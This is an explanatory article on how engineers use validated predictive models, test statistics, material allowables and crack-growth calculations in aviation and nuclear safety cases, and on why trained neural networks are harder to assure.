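# Validated predictive models in engineering safety cases, and what trained neural networks lack

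## Why a safety case needs predictions as well as tests

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. Operators of nuclear plants, offshore platforms and railways write safety cases for their own staff and for the regulator, and aircraft makers assemble much the same material for certification. A large part of it is prediction. An airliner has to survive a gust it may meet once in its life, and a reactor has to survive a burst pipe that nobody will ever test on the finished plant. Engineers therefore calculate what would happen using predictive models, which are descriptions, usually mathematical, of how the system behaves. Regulators accept the calculations after checking where the equations, data and computer programs came from. Developers of AI models (trained neural networks offered for use, such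 as large language models) have also begun to write safety arguments, but they have far less to base calculations on.

### Claim, argument and evidence

A British nuclear operator must produce an adequate safety case for its operations as a condition of its site licence, and the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges whether the case is adequate. ONR's *Safety Assessment Principles for Nuclear Facilities* (2014) uses the term for all the documents with which a designer or operator demonstrates safety. A draft revision, ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)* (2026), says those documents should form a trail from claims through arguments to evidence. A claim is a statement about safety that could turn out to be false. Evidence is whatever someone has measured, tested, calculated or recorded, and the argument is the reasoning that connects it to the claim.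 Safety cases can grow beyond what their purpose requires. ONR's *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) announced simpler guidance, intended to make them documents that operators once again use to run the plant.

A steel vessel holds a reactor's core and its pressurised water. If the vessel burst, nobody could count on the plant's other systems to keep the core cooled. The operator therefore claims that it will not burst, and that designers may leave the event out of the accidents the plant has to withstand. In the draft revision, ONR expects such claims only for robust passive components, above all those that hold a reactor's pressure, and asks for evidence covering the most demanding situations anywhere in the case. The operator can pressurise the finished vessel, cold, to somewhat more than its working pressure, but cannot burst a few hundred identical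 vessels to see how the results vary, or wait forty years for neutrons to embrittle the steel before deciding whether to start up. The operator therefore has to calculate the stress in the wall during the worst transient, the largest crack that inspectors could have missed, and the toughness that the irradiated steel will still have.

*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes the same process for aircraft in eight steps, using an autopilot as the example. Engineers describe the environment (aerodynamics, weather, the sensors and how often they fail) and what the autopilot must do in it, such as keep the aircraft within an altitude band. They look for ways this could hurt someone, such as an uncommanded pitch-down, and write safety requirements against each. The event must not be expected to occur in the whole life of all aircraft of the type, and no single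 fault may cause a catastrophe. The engineers check that the requirements deal with every hazard, specify how the autopilot will work, build it and verify it against the specification. Finally, they assemble the case that all of this was enough.

According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft accident has been caused by a failure of verification. They trace the accidents to requirements that missed or misjudged a hazard. Their most egregious example is the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, where the engineers had not dealt with a fault in a single angle-of-attack sensor. More testing of the software against its specification would have done little to prevent those crashes.

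### What a clean test record can prove

It would be simpler to run the finished system for long enough and count the failures. How long is long enough follows from a short calculation. Suppose a system fails with probability q on each trial, where a trial might be a flight, a demand on a shutdown system or a question put to a chatbot, and suppose the trials are independent. The system passes one trial with probability 1 − q, and passes n in a row with probability

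(1 − q)ⁿ.

Now suppose testers have run n trials and seen no failure. Large values of q make that record implausible. The usual convention is to rule out every q that would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time, which puts the limit where

(1 − q)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − q) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.0. For small q, ln(1 − q) is very nearly −q, and so

q ≈ 3/n.

If a system has zero failures in n trials, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability of failure per trial, q, is at most about 3/n. A thousand trials without a failure therefore show only that q is at most about 3 in a thousand. This bound is the same whether the system is perfect or is mediocre and got lucky. For 99% confidence, the bound rises to 4.6/n. If there is a single failure in the n trials, the 95% bound rises to about 4.7/n.

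The rule also depends on three conditions. The probability q has to stay constant, the trials have to represent the conditions of real use in the right proportions, and someone has to notice each failure. For a complicated program, noticing a failure can take longer than running the program.

For equipment that runs continuously, testers count hours instead of trials, and T hours without failure bound the failure rate at about 3/T per hour. Civil aviation's target for a catastrophic failure condition is less than one in a billion hours, or 10⁻⁹ per hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives this figure from an objective of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together, shared among about 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Testers would need 3 billion failure-free hours to support 10⁻⁹ per hour with 95% confidence. That would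 take 342,000 years on one unit, or 342 years on a thousand units running day and night, and a change to the design would raise doubt about whether the earlier hours still applied.

The target is not unreasonably strict. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite an estimate that at this rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have roughly a one-in-ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. The system is also likely to be one of many critical ones on board.

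Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reach the same conclusion with a slightly different calculation. Their target, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour mission, is ten times stricter. A system that only just met it would run for an average of 10¹⁰ hours before its first failure, which is 1.14 million years of testing on one unit or 114 years on ten thousand. A dependable test would take even longer, because stopping at the first failure carries a large risk of passing a bad system or rejecting a good one.

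Littlewood and Strigini calculate a probability directly, instead of a confidence level. If an observer who knows nothing about a program's failure rate watches it run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it survives another t hours is t₀/(t₀ + t). After a thousand hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving a thousand more. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a million hours, but will test for only a thousand, must already have roughly that much confidence before the test begins.

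One proposed way around this is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried it on published data from six programs. For one program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, and the trend line reached their target after 23 repairs. If the trend held that far, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

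The benefit of redundancy depends on whether failures are independent. Suppose three teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in 10¹² executions, or roughly 10⁻⁸ per hour at one execution per second. Without assuming independence, Butler and Finelli calculate that the hourly failure probability could be anywhere between zero and about one in a hundred. In the best-known experiment, which they describe, Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more coincident failures than independence allows. Programmers make mistakes on the same hard cases. A team could try to measure coincident failures in its own system, but these have to be as rare as the failures it set out to bound, so it would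 face the same testing problem.

Testing works for a system that acts rarely and runs quickly. By Butler and Finelli's arithmetic, a program that receives one input a month in service, and that testers can run in a tenth of a second, would need 16 days of testing. A flight-control computer, by contrast, takes at least ten inputs every second. Testing is also feasible when the reliability target is modest. Littlewood and Strigini cite British nuclear guidance of the time under which nobody could assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 realistic demands without a failure would support that figure, which is laborious but possible. The plant then needs separate safety mechanisms to provide the rest of the required safety.

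Aviation authorities set no numerical failure rate for airliner software because they accepted that no available method could justify one. They relied on good development practice instead.

Besides the time it takes, testing is limited by the conditions it can cover, and adding test units does not remove that limit. A system's failure rate depends on its environment, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a rate measured in one environment to determine the rate in another. The reactor accidents that matter most involve conditions that the operator intends never to create.

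### Prediction with a margin

Structural engineers rarely have this problem, because their confidence doesn't come from counting test results. Suppose a steel rod with a cross-section of 500 square millimetres has to carry 100 kilonewtons. Stress in any such rod is force divided by area, so here it is 200 megapascals. Laboratories have pulled coupons (small standard specimens) of the same steel until they broke, and statisticians have used the scattered results to set a strength value for design, say 400 megapascals. The calculated stress is half that value, and the difference between the two is the margin. Because engineers know how steel fails, they also know to check for fatigue, in which a load that comes and goes can crack the rod at stresses well below 400 megapascals. If a shape is too complex for a hand formula, they calculate the stress with a simulation code (a computer program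 that solves the model's equations) that has been checked against mathematics and experiment.

None of this testing takes a billion hours, because a batch of coupons represents every rod of that steel, and a rod that has held 200 kilonewtons undamaged will hold 100. Littlewood and Strigini list this kind of over-design among the things that give other engineers confidence beyond their tests, along with a well-understood theory, extensively debugged prototypes, simple designs and small steps from earlier designs that worked. They explain that over-design mostly doesn't carry over to software because it needs a stress that engineers can identify and increase, and a response that changes smoothly with that stress. Programs usually meet neither condition, because they fail on particular combinations of events that no overload test will find.

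Prediction alone does not establish a one-in-a-billion chance of failure either. A wrong model produces design errors, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that reliability figures for hardware have traditionally left these out and covered only physical breakdown. But engineers can investigate within a working lifetime whether a particular model, with its data, is right for a particular plant in a particular accident.

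### The assessor's checklist

ONR has eight principles for that investigation, numbered AV.1 to AV.8, and its inspectors follow them through a guide last revised in April 2026, ONR's *Assurance of validity of data and models*. In brief, an assessor asks:

| Principle | Question |
| --- | --- |
| AV.1 Theoretical models | Does the model represent the real plant and site closely enough? |
| AV.2 Calculation methods | Do the equations represent the physical and chemical processes that will take place? |
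| AV.3 Use of data | Are the input data valid for these circumstances? |
| AV.4 Quality assurance | Do developers and users work under quality controls that catch errors in code, data and input? |
| AV.5 Documentation | Could an outsider review the methods, models and data from the documents? |
| AV.6 Sensitivity studies | How far do the conclusions move when assumptions, data or methods change? |
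| AV.7 Data collection | Does the operator gather data throughout the plant's life to check the analysis? |
| AV.8 Update and review | Does the operator revisit the analysis periodically, and when plant, knowledge or methods change? |

Most of the work falls under AV.2. Verification shows that a calculation method correctly implements its model, and validation shows that the method reproduces how the plant behaves. Inspectors spend their time on validation because it is much harder to show. The operator has to validate the method for each application, since ONR does not approve methods once and for all. Where possible, the operator validates it against experiments that resemble the expected plant condition, and the range of the validation has to cover the range of use. A model's domain of validity is the set of conditions over which it has proved accurate enough, and an operator who goes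 outside it has to justify the extrapolation.

The guide also warns inspectors to look for analysts who tune a model until it fits, pick the experiments that agree with it, or rerun an uncertainty analysis until the result is favourable. Blind prediction, where analysts commit to a result before they see the measurement, would be a better test, but ONR concedes that it rarely happens. Under AV.6, the guide singles out cliff edges, points at which a small change in conditions causes a large change in outcome, so an ordinary margin gives little protection near them.

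The draft revision reduces the eight principles to five. It combines the first two with documentation, and data collection with update and review. The substance is much the same, but the original eight make a more detailed checklist. ONR (2026) took comments on the draft until 18 September 2026 and intends to publish the final edition by the end of the year.

### How a trained network differs

A neural network is a program made mostly of numbers. It converts its input into a list of numbers and passes them through a series of layers, often dozens. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple function, such as replacing negative values with zero. The weights start out random. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, scores how far the output is from the desired one, uses calculus to work out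 which way each weight should move to improve the score, and adjusts all the weights slightly. It repeats this many times. For a large language model, the first and longest stage of training is predicting the next fragment of a text, and later stages reward answers that people or automatic checks prefer. Developers choose the layout of the layers, the examples and the scoring rule, but nobody writes down the network's behaviour. It depends on billions of weights that no person set, and developers find out what the network does by running it.

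Developers can read every weight in a network and know the arithmetic it performs, but they have no short description from which they could calculate what it will do on an untried input. Engineers working with steel have such descriptions, such as the formula for stress, which is force divided by area. Bloomfield and Rushby place the problem in the specification and verification steps of their process, which both require engineers to understand how the system works. General-purpose models also cause problems in the earlier steps, because the developer does not know where customers will use them.

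That leaves assessors with black-box methods such as random testing and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), which Bloomfield and Rushby judge to provide very low confidence. Random testing can at best establish the 3/n bound. Red-teaming does not meet the conditions for even that bound, because attackers do not choose inputs in the same proportions as users. Bloomfield and Rushby would rather rely on another component, such as a guard, which is a simpler program that is separately assured to a high standard and checks the network's behaviour as it runs.

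## Setting a safe strength value from test specimens

The steel rod in the previous section had a calculated stress of 200 megapascals (MPa) and a strength value of 400 MPa. The strength value comes from breaking test specimens, and no two specimens of the same steel break at quite the same stress. Designers therefore use a design allowable, which is a strength value that a stated share of the material exceeds, with stated confidence. They don't use the average because roughly half of the steel is weaker than that.

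### What the aircraft rules require

US airliners must meet 14 CFR 25.613, *Material strength properties and material design values* (current text in eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations). The manufacturer must test enough material made to an approved specification to set design values statistically. The required probability that the material's strength exceeds the design value depends on what happens if a part breaks. If the load passes through a single member whose failure would make the component lose its structural integrity, the probability must be 99%, with 95% confidence. If other members would safely take over the load, 90% with 95% confidence is enough. Engineers call these design values A-basis and B-basis, respectively.

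A B-basis value allows up to a tenth of the material to be weaker than the strength used in the calculation. This weaker material still breaks only if the stress reaches its actual strength, and designers normally multiply the largest load they expect in service by 1.5 before calculating the stress. The rule also requires them to allow for temperature and moisture where these matter. They may use a higher strength value if they test a specimen from every item before use.

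Most designers of metal parts look the values up in the Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) handbook. The research institute Battelle runs it with government and industry, and Hall (2023), in *MMPDS Framework for Characterization and Use of Additive Metals*, traces the handbook's lineage to 1937. According to Battelle's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)* (2024), the handbook has 2,700 pages and covers more than 400 material specifications. Its A-basis value is the lower of the statistical bound and the minimum strength in the purchasing specification. Using the lower value makes sense because a mill may deliver metal that only just meets the specification.

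For composites, the Composite Materials Handbook (CMH-17) sets out the statistical methods and the minimum amounts of data. The National Center for Advanced Materials Performance (NCAMP) at Wichita State University applies them to materials in a database that aircraft companies share.

### Making and breaking the coupons

Chavez-Salas (2025) analysed the results of a recent NCAMP qualification in *Syensqo (Formerly Solvay) EP2190 IMS65 Unitape Gr 145 RC 35% Material Allowables*. The material is a tape of carbon fibres in resin, which manufacturers stack in layers and cure with heat. The specification and the curing process were fixed before the tests, and separate documents control the fibre, the other raw materials and the equipment that makes them. The manufacturer made and broke the coupons at its site in California, while NCAMP representatives inspected the panels and witnessed the testing.

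The coupons have to come from several batches because a single batch shows only the variation in strength within that batch. CMH-17 requires at least three batches and 18 coupons for a B-basis value, and five batches and 55 coupons for an A-basis value. The minimums for metals are higher, at 100 tests from ten heats (separate melts of the metal) and ten lots, according to Rubadue (2015) in *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS)*.

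The laboratory pulled specimens of the carbon tape along the fibres in five conditions, from −55 °C to 121 °C, with some specimens wet. It also tested the tape in tension across the fibres, and in compression, shear and bending. When tested wet at 107 °C, 18 specimens from three batches had a mean tensile strength along the fibres of 2,495 MPa, with a standard deviation of 102 MPa.

### Checking that the results belong together

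Analysts first look for outliers. They take the coupon whose strength is furthest from the mean, divide the difference by the standard deviation, and compare the result with a limit that depends on the number of coupons. In the hot, wet tests, the weakest coupon broke at 2,201 MPa, which is 2.88 standard deviations below the mean. The limit for 18 coupons is about 2.65, so this coupon counted as an outlier, but the analysts kept it. A weak result may come from a botched test, but it may also be the weakness that the tests are meant to find, so analysts who discard one have to record the reason.

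Next, the analysts check whether the batches are alike enough to treat as a single population. The k-sample Anderson-Darling test ranks all the results together and measures how far each batch's distribution departs from the combined one. If the difference is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the analysts may not simply pool the coupons. They instead use analysis of variance, which separates the scatter between batches from the scatter within them. The more the batches differ, the closer this method comes to treating each batch as a single data point, so 24 coupons from four batches can count for little more than four. Under CMH-17, the result counts as a basis value only if there are at least five batches, and is otherwise just an estimate.

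Finally, the analysts choose a distribution. They try the bell-shaped normal distribution first, then the Weibull and lognormal distributions, which can be lopsided, and reject any that fits too poorly. If all three fail, they use a method that assumes no particular shape. Passing the fit test is weak evidence about the tail of the distribution, where the allowable lies. A set of 55 coupons contains, on average, about half a coupon from the weakest 1% of the material, so an A-basis value calculated from it relies on the assumed shape in a region with almost no data. Rubadue notes that metals do not follow the normal distribution, and gives 100 results as the minimum for measuring how lopsided their distribution is.

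### The mean minus k standard deviations

If the results are normally distributed, the allowable is

x̄ − k·s,

where x̄ is the mean of the coupons, s is their standard deviation and k is a factor that depends on how many there are. If engineers knew the true mean μ and true standard deviation σ of the whole population, k would be 1.282 for a B-basis value, because 90% of a normal population lies above μ − 1.282σ. For an A-basis value, it would be 2.326.

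They know only the coupons, though, and another set would have given a different mean and standard deviation. The factor k therefore has to be large enough that, if many laboratories repeated the whole exercise, 95% of them would calculate a value at or below the true one:

P(x̄ − k·s ≤ μ − 1.282σ) = 0.95.

Rearranging the inequality gives

√n·(x̄ − μ + 1.282σ)/s ≤ k·√n.

The left-hand side follows a noncentral t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom and a noncentrality of 1.282√n, so k is that distribution's 95th percentile divided by √n. Statisticians have tabulated k, and Chavez-Salas gives approximations that agree with the tables to within 0.2% for 16 or more coupons.

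Suppose the coupons have a mean of 500 MPa and a standard deviation of 20 MPa. The tabulated factors then give these allowables:

| Coupons | k for B-basis | B-basis (MPa) | k for A-basis | A-basis (MPa) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2.35 | 453 | 3.98 | 420 |
| 30 | 1.78 | 464 | 3.06 | 439 |
| 100 | 1.53 | 469 | 2.68 | 446 |
| No limit | 1.28 | 474 | 2.33 | 453 |

The material is the same in every row. The A-basis strength is 33 MPa lower with ten coupons than with unlimited data only because ten coupons give a poor estimate of the scatter. Going from ten coupons to 30 recovers more than half of that difference, and the next 70 coupons recover much less. Neal, Rudalevige and Vangel (1991), in *Small Sample Design Allowables from Paired Data Sets*, looked for ways to reduce this penalty by pooling a small sample with a larger, earlier one. Their motive was the cost of testing, which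 had exceeded 20 million dollars for one manufacturer's composite tail section.

When no distribution fits, analysts can use the lowest coupon as the allowable, provided they have enough coupons. The number needed follows from the zero-failure formula in the previous section. The lowest of n coupons is too high to serve as a B-basis value only if every one of them happened to come from the stronger 90% of the material, which has a probability of 0.9ⁿ. This has to be no more than 5%:

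0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.9 = 28.4.

Without assuming a distribution, analysts need at least 29 coupons for a B-basis value. An A-basis value takes 299, because the condition is 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05. With smaller samples, NCAMP's analysts can use the Hanson-Koopmans method, which makes a weaker assumption about shape than choosing a specific distribution and sets the allowable below the lowest measured coupon strength.

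### What the tests of the carbon tape produced

For the 18 hot, wet coupons, k is 1.97 and the formula gives a B-basis value of 2,294 MPa. NCAMP recommends a lower value, 2,197 MPa, which is just below the strength of the weakest coupon. Chavez-Salas explains that qualification coupons usually vary less than the material will in production. The manufacturer typically makes all the batches within two or three weeks, and some of the ingredients may come from the same production run, so the three batches may not be truly separate. Until about 8 to 15 production batches have been tested, CMH-17 lets analysts raise an implausibly small scatter before they calculate the B-basis value. Here they raised the standard deviation from 4.1% to 6.0% of the mean.

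The room-temperature tests used more coupons, 24 from four batches, but produced no recommended value because the batches failed the Anderson-Darling test. Had they passed, the same mean and standard deviation would have given a B-basis value of about 2,710 MPa. Analysis of variance gave 2,355 MPa, which counts only as an estimate because there were four batches instead of five. In tests across the fibres at −55 °C, 13 coupons from two batches averaged 71 MPa, but they varied so much that the estimated B-basis strength was zero.

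None of the lengthwise results qualifies as an A-basis value, because no condition had five batches or 55 coupons. A designer would need more data, or the regulator's agreement to some other value, to use this tape in a single member that must not fail.

### When the process changes

The 95% confidence accounts only for chance in which coupons the laboratory tested. It depends on the assumptions that the coupons represent the material in the finished part and that the factory will keep producing material from the same population. Both assumptions would matter just as much for a sample of an AI model's answers.

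Suppose that the material in the example has a true mean of 500 MPa and a true standard deviation of 20 MPa, and that the designer uses the allowables from 30 coupons. About 4% of the material is then weaker than the B-basis value and 0.1% is weaker than the A-basis value, well within the limits of 10% and 1%. If a change in the curing process lowers the mean by 30 MPa, or 6%, without changing the scatter, 39% of the material is weaker than the B-basis value and about 6% is weaker than the A-basis value. Both shares now exceed their limits, although the original calculation was correct for the material made before the change.

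Buyers guard against this by testing new material as it arrives. For five coupons, NCAMP's method requires the mean to be no more than 1.143 standard deviations below the qualification mean, and the weakest coupon no more than 3.072 below it. In the example, the mean would have to be at least 477 MPa. The weakened material would fail that check about four times in five, so one batch could pass, but several in a row probably would not all pass. A smaller drop in strength would be harder to detect.

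Chavez-Salas also tells aircraft companies to assume that the published values do not apply to tape bought to any other specification. A company making parts from the tape may use the values if it first shows, with a smaller set of tests, that it can reproduce the original properties. NCAMP calls this equivalency. The company and the certifying agency must agree on the test plan for each aircraft programme.

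### Printed metals and the C- and D-basis

It is harder to keep the material population consistent when metal is printed. A rolling mill makes plate by a mature process and the buyer mostly shapes it afterwards, whereas a printer creates the metal and the part together by melting powder or wire a little at a time. The US Federal Aviation Administration says in a draft policy, *Use of Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook*, that strength can differ between manufacturers, facilities, and even two machines of the same model. Hall, James and colleagues explain in *MMPDS Volume 2 Framework for Material Allowables of Additively Manufactured Metals* that the existing guidelines, written for sheet, plate and bar, were not sufficient for printed metals.

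Battelle therefore started a second volume of the handbook, with its own C-basis and D-basis values. Statistically, C matches A and D matches B. Under the draft policy, the FAA accepts A- and B-basis values from the first volume as they stand, but anyone using a C- or D-basis value has to show, with tests or other evidence, that their own machines and procedures produce equivalent metal and that the process is stable. If they later change a key process variable, they may have to test again. The handbook gives no method for showing this, so applicants have to propose their own.

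The second volume has been slow to fill. Neither its 2024 edition nor the next one, SAE International's *Metallic Materials Properties Development and Standardization (MMPDS) Handbook* (2025), had any material values. The committee approved its first printed alloy, a titanium alloy from the company Norsk Titanium, in September 2025, according to Battelle's *Minutes of the 46th MMPDS Coordination Meeting* (2026). It also began investigating the alloy's properties close to the plate on which it is printed, where the material might differ from coupons cut further up. Battelle's *Highlight of Changes in MMPDS-2026, Volume II* (2026) lists the volume's first titanium chapter, on an alloy printed from wire.

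Strength values for more materials are being developed, at considerable expense. Advanced Materials & Processes (2025), a trade magazine, describes a project that has tested a nickel alloy printed on five machines from three manufacturers and still needs to expand to ten heats of powder and 20 manufacturing lots. *Project JMADD* (2025), from Wichita State's aviation research institute (NIAR), describes the institute's ongoing tests of a titanium alloy printed on five machines in three directions.

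Print direction can affect strength as much as the choice of machine. Castillo (2026), in *Stratasys Inc. Additively Manufactured Antero(R) 840CN03 Material Allowables Statistical Analysis Report*, analysed coupons of a printed plastic from six sites, in four batches. At room temperature, 32 coupons printed flat had a mean strength of 76 MPa and a B-basis value of 68 MPa. Another 32, printed upright so that the load pulled the layers apart, had a mean of 54 MPa and a B-basis value of 43 MPa. A designer who applied the flat B-basis value to an upright part would assume more strength than the average upright coupon had.

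### From coupon to full structure

Even a sound allowable describes only plain material, while real parts have holes, joints and dents. The FAA distinguishes the material allowable from the design value, which represents the finished part. Engineers derive the design value from the allowable through building-block tests, usually drawn as a pyramid. Hundreds or thousands of coupons form the base. The next levels are elements, such as a strip with a bolt hole, then joints and stiffened panels, and the top is a complete wing or fuselage.

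The second level already makes a large difference. Along with the plain tape, NCAMP tested laminates, whose layers run in several directions. In one common arrangement at room temperature, plain coupons had a mean tensile strength of 931 MPa, and coupons with an open hole averaged 515 MPa. In compression, plain coupons averaged 604 MPa, and coupons that had first taken an impact averaged 334 MPa. A designer who knew only the plain strength would overestimate the strength of a drilled or dented panel by 80% or more. These tests all break the specimen with a single steadily increasing load, so they do not cover fatigue either.

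Engineers could in principle skip the lower levels and test only finished wings, but they would need at least 29 wings for a distribution-free B-basis value. Coupons are cheap enough to break in large numbers, so engineers use them to gather the statistics. They use larger specimens to capture effects that coupons don't show, such as load sharing among several bolts, buckling in a thin panel, or a defect that appears only when a factory cures a large part.

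At the top level there is often only one specimen, and a single result cannot establish a tolerance bound. Engineers mainly use this test to check their calculations. Beforehand, they use the lower-level data to predict how the wing will bend, how much it will stretch at each gauge and what load it will carry. If the measurements differ from the predictions, or the wing breaks somewhere unexpected, the engineers have missed something that the smaller specimens could not show, so testing more coupons will not reveal it.

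## Predicting how a part will fail

The strength values in the previous section do not cover parts that carry loads well below their strength for years while a crack grows or a wire thins, and then fail under an ordinary load. To predict when this will happen, engineers use physics of failure, which means calculating a part's life from the physical process that will end it. IEEE's *Physics Of Failure* traces the approach to microelectronics engineers in the 1960s. An analysis has six steps:

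1. List the mechanisms that could make the part fail, and where each would act.
2. Find the stress that drives each mechanism, such as a repeated load, heat or electric current.
3. Fit a rate law to laboratory measurements, so that a given stress implies a given speed of damage.
4. Set the limit state, which is the amount of damage at which the part no longer does its job.
5. Calculate how long the damage takes to reach that limit.
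6. Choose inspections, a replacement date or a margin to suit.

Peter, Das and Pecht (2015) give a similar list for electronics in *Critique of MIL-HDBK-217*. They also want engineers to work out how much each input varies, so that the result is a spread of lifetimes instead of a single number.

### A growing crack

A crack concentrates stress at its tip, and each time the load rises and falls, the tip can advance slightly. How far it advances depends on the range of stress intensity, ΔK. For a crack through a wide plate,

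ΔK = Δσ√(πa),

where Δσ is the difference between the highest and lowest stress in the cycle and a is the crack's size (strictly, half its length). Laboratories grow cracks in coupons and measure them as the cycles accumulate. Over a broad middle range, the results follow a rule known as the Paris law:

da/dN = C(ΔK)^m.

Here da/dN is the crack's growth per cycle, and C and m are constants for the material and its surroundings. Suppose m is 3, C is 10⁻¹¹ (with growth in metres per cycle and ΔK in MPa√m) and the stress range is 100 MPa. A 1 mm crack then grows by 1.8 nanometres per cycle. At 25 mm it grows 125 times as fast.

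The plate breaks when the stress intensity under the largest load reaches the material's fracture toughness. If the toughness is 56 MPa√m and the largest stress is 200 MPa, that happens at 25 mm, which is therefore the limit state. Adding up the cycles needed for each small step of growth, from a starting size a₀ to a final size a₁, gives

N = 2/(C·Δσ³·π^1.5) × (1/√a₀ − 1/√a₁).

With sizes in metres, the first factor is about 35,920. For growth from 1 mm to 25 mm, the bracket is 31.62 − 6.32, which gives a life of about 909,000 cycles. Starting from 2 mm, the life is about 576,000 cycles, so the first millimetre of growth takes up more than a third of the total. A tougher plate that could tolerate a 50 mm crack would last only 7% longer. The stress range matters more because it is cubed, so a range 10% higher than the engineers assumed shortens the life by a quarter.

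### From crack growth to inspections

The US rule on fatigue in airliners, 14 CFR 25.571, relies mainly on damage tolerance. Manufacturers assume the structure will crack and show that someone will find the crack before it becomes dangerous. The FAA's *Damage tolerance data for repairs and alterations* dates the requirement for new aircraft types to 1978.

The guidance on how to comply, the FAA's *Damage Tolerance and Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (2011), calls for two calculations from the growth curve. The first sets the date of the first inspection. Where a broken member might go unnoticed until the rest of the structure fails, the manufacturer assumes that the new part contains the largest flaw that manufacturing or service damage would probably leave, and calculates how long that flaw would take to grow. The second sets the interval between later inspections. For this, the manufacturer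 calculates the time from when inspectors could first detect a crack to when the structure could only just carry the largest load expected in service.

Suppose the largest probable flaw in the example is 1 mm, and each flight applies 20 of the load cycles. The flaw becomes critical after about 45,000 flights, and a manufacturer who halves this for safety schedules the first inspection at about 22,700. For the later inspections, suppose the manufacturer wants three chances to find the crack and divides the remaining life by three:

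| Smallest crack that inspectors reliably find | Cycles left until 25 mm | Inspection interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 mm | 576,000 | 9,600 flights |
| 5 mm | 281,000 | 4,700 flights |
| 10 mm | 132,000 | 2,200 flights |

If each of the three inspections had a one-in-ten chance of missing the crack, and the misses were independent, all three would miss it one time in a thousand. The misses may not be independent if the crack is hidden under a bolt head.

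The FAA lets manufacturers use average material properties in these analyses, rather than cautious values like the strengths in the previous section, so the factors applied to the intervals have to allow for scatter. It expects manufacturers to support the growth calculations with tests, and the assumed stresses with measured flight and ground loads.

Inspection alone does not work for widespread fatigue damage, in which many small cracks develop at similar details, such as the holes along a row of rivets. Each crack may be too small to find reliably, yet together they can weaken the structure. The damage-tolerance rule did not require a full-scale test for this damage until FAA's *Fatigue Evaluation of Structure* (1998) added the requirement. The manufacturer now also sets a limit of validity, a number of flights or hours beyond which the aircraft may not operate because the evidence no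 longer covers it. An aircraft may enter service before the full-scale fatigue test is complete, but until it is, no aircraft of the type may exceed half the number of cycles the test structure has survived.

### Heat and electronics

In a chip, current can slowly carry metal atoms along a wire until a gap opens, which engineers call electromigration. Heat speeds it up. An atom needs a minimum energy to move, the activation energy Eₐ, and more atoms have that energy when the metal is hot. The Arrhenius law makes the rate proportional to exp(−Eₐ/kT), where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts (eV) per kelvin. The damage done in an hour at a test temperature, compared with an hour in use, is therefore

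exp[(Eₐ/k) × (1/T_use − 1/T_test)].

For an activation energy of 0.7 eV, a test at 125 °C (398 K) speeds up damage by a factor of exp(4.35), or about 78, compared with use at 55 °C (328 K). So 1,000 hours in the oven, or about six weeks, does as much damage as nearly nine years of use.

The law also extends the results of a failure-free test to lower temperatures. If 100 chips run for 1,000 hours at 125 °C without a failure, the 3/T rule from the first section bounds their failure rate at 30 per million hours. Multiplying the test hours by 78 lowers the bound to about 0.4 per million hours at 55 °C, if the failure rate is constant and this mechanism is the only one that matters.

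Most of that improvement depends on the activation energy, which engineers estimate by testing at two or more temperatures. If chips last 3.3 times as long at 125 °C as at 150 °C, the activation energy is about 0.7 eV. If the ratio is 2.4, it is about 0.5 eV, and an hour at 125 °C is equivalent to 22 hours of use at 55 °C instead of 78. A modest error in the oven tests can become a large one when engineers extrapolate to 55 °C.

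### The dispute over handbook failure rates

An older way to predict the reliability of electronics uses past failure data without modeling how parts fail. The US Department of Defense's *Reliability Prediction of Electronic Equipment* (1995), better known as MIL-HDBK-217, provides a base failure rate for each type of part, fitted to that data. For a transistor, the engineer multiplies this rate by factors for temperature, power rating, voltage, quality and environment. The engineer then adds the parts' rates to get a rate for the whole circuit. If a board has 300 parts that average 0.01 failures per million hours, the predicted rate is 3 per million hours, or about one failure every 333,000 hours.

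A US National Research Council panel rejected this approach in *Reliability Growth* (2015) and wanted the Department of Defense to stop using all versions of the handbook. The panel objected that failure rates are not constant, since defective parts fail early and others wear out later. The handbook's method also ignores the causes of failure, and a curve fitted to old parts cannot cover new ones. In a critique included as an appendix to the panel's report, Peter and colleagues write that when engineers extended an early edition's memory-chip model to a larger chip, the calculated time between failures was 13 seconds.

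The predictions have also matched measurements poorly. Peter and colleagues report a 1987 test of radios from nine suppliers, in which two radios had the same predicted time between failures, 2,000 hours. One achieved 624 hours and the other 51. A third was predicted to achieve 2,304 hours and achieved 6,903. The predictions had some success in ranking the radios. The two lowest predictions were for two of the three worst radios, and the rank correlation works out at about 0.5, but with only nine radios that could easily be chance.

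*Reliability Predictions* (Jais, Werner and Das, 2013) collected results from a wider range of US defence systems. According to Peter and colleagues' summary, the predicted times between failures were 1.2 to 218 times the demonstrated ones and were no use for comparing systems. These critics are not neutral, since Das worked on both papers and the appendix's three authors all belong to a University of Maryland centre that works on physics of failure.

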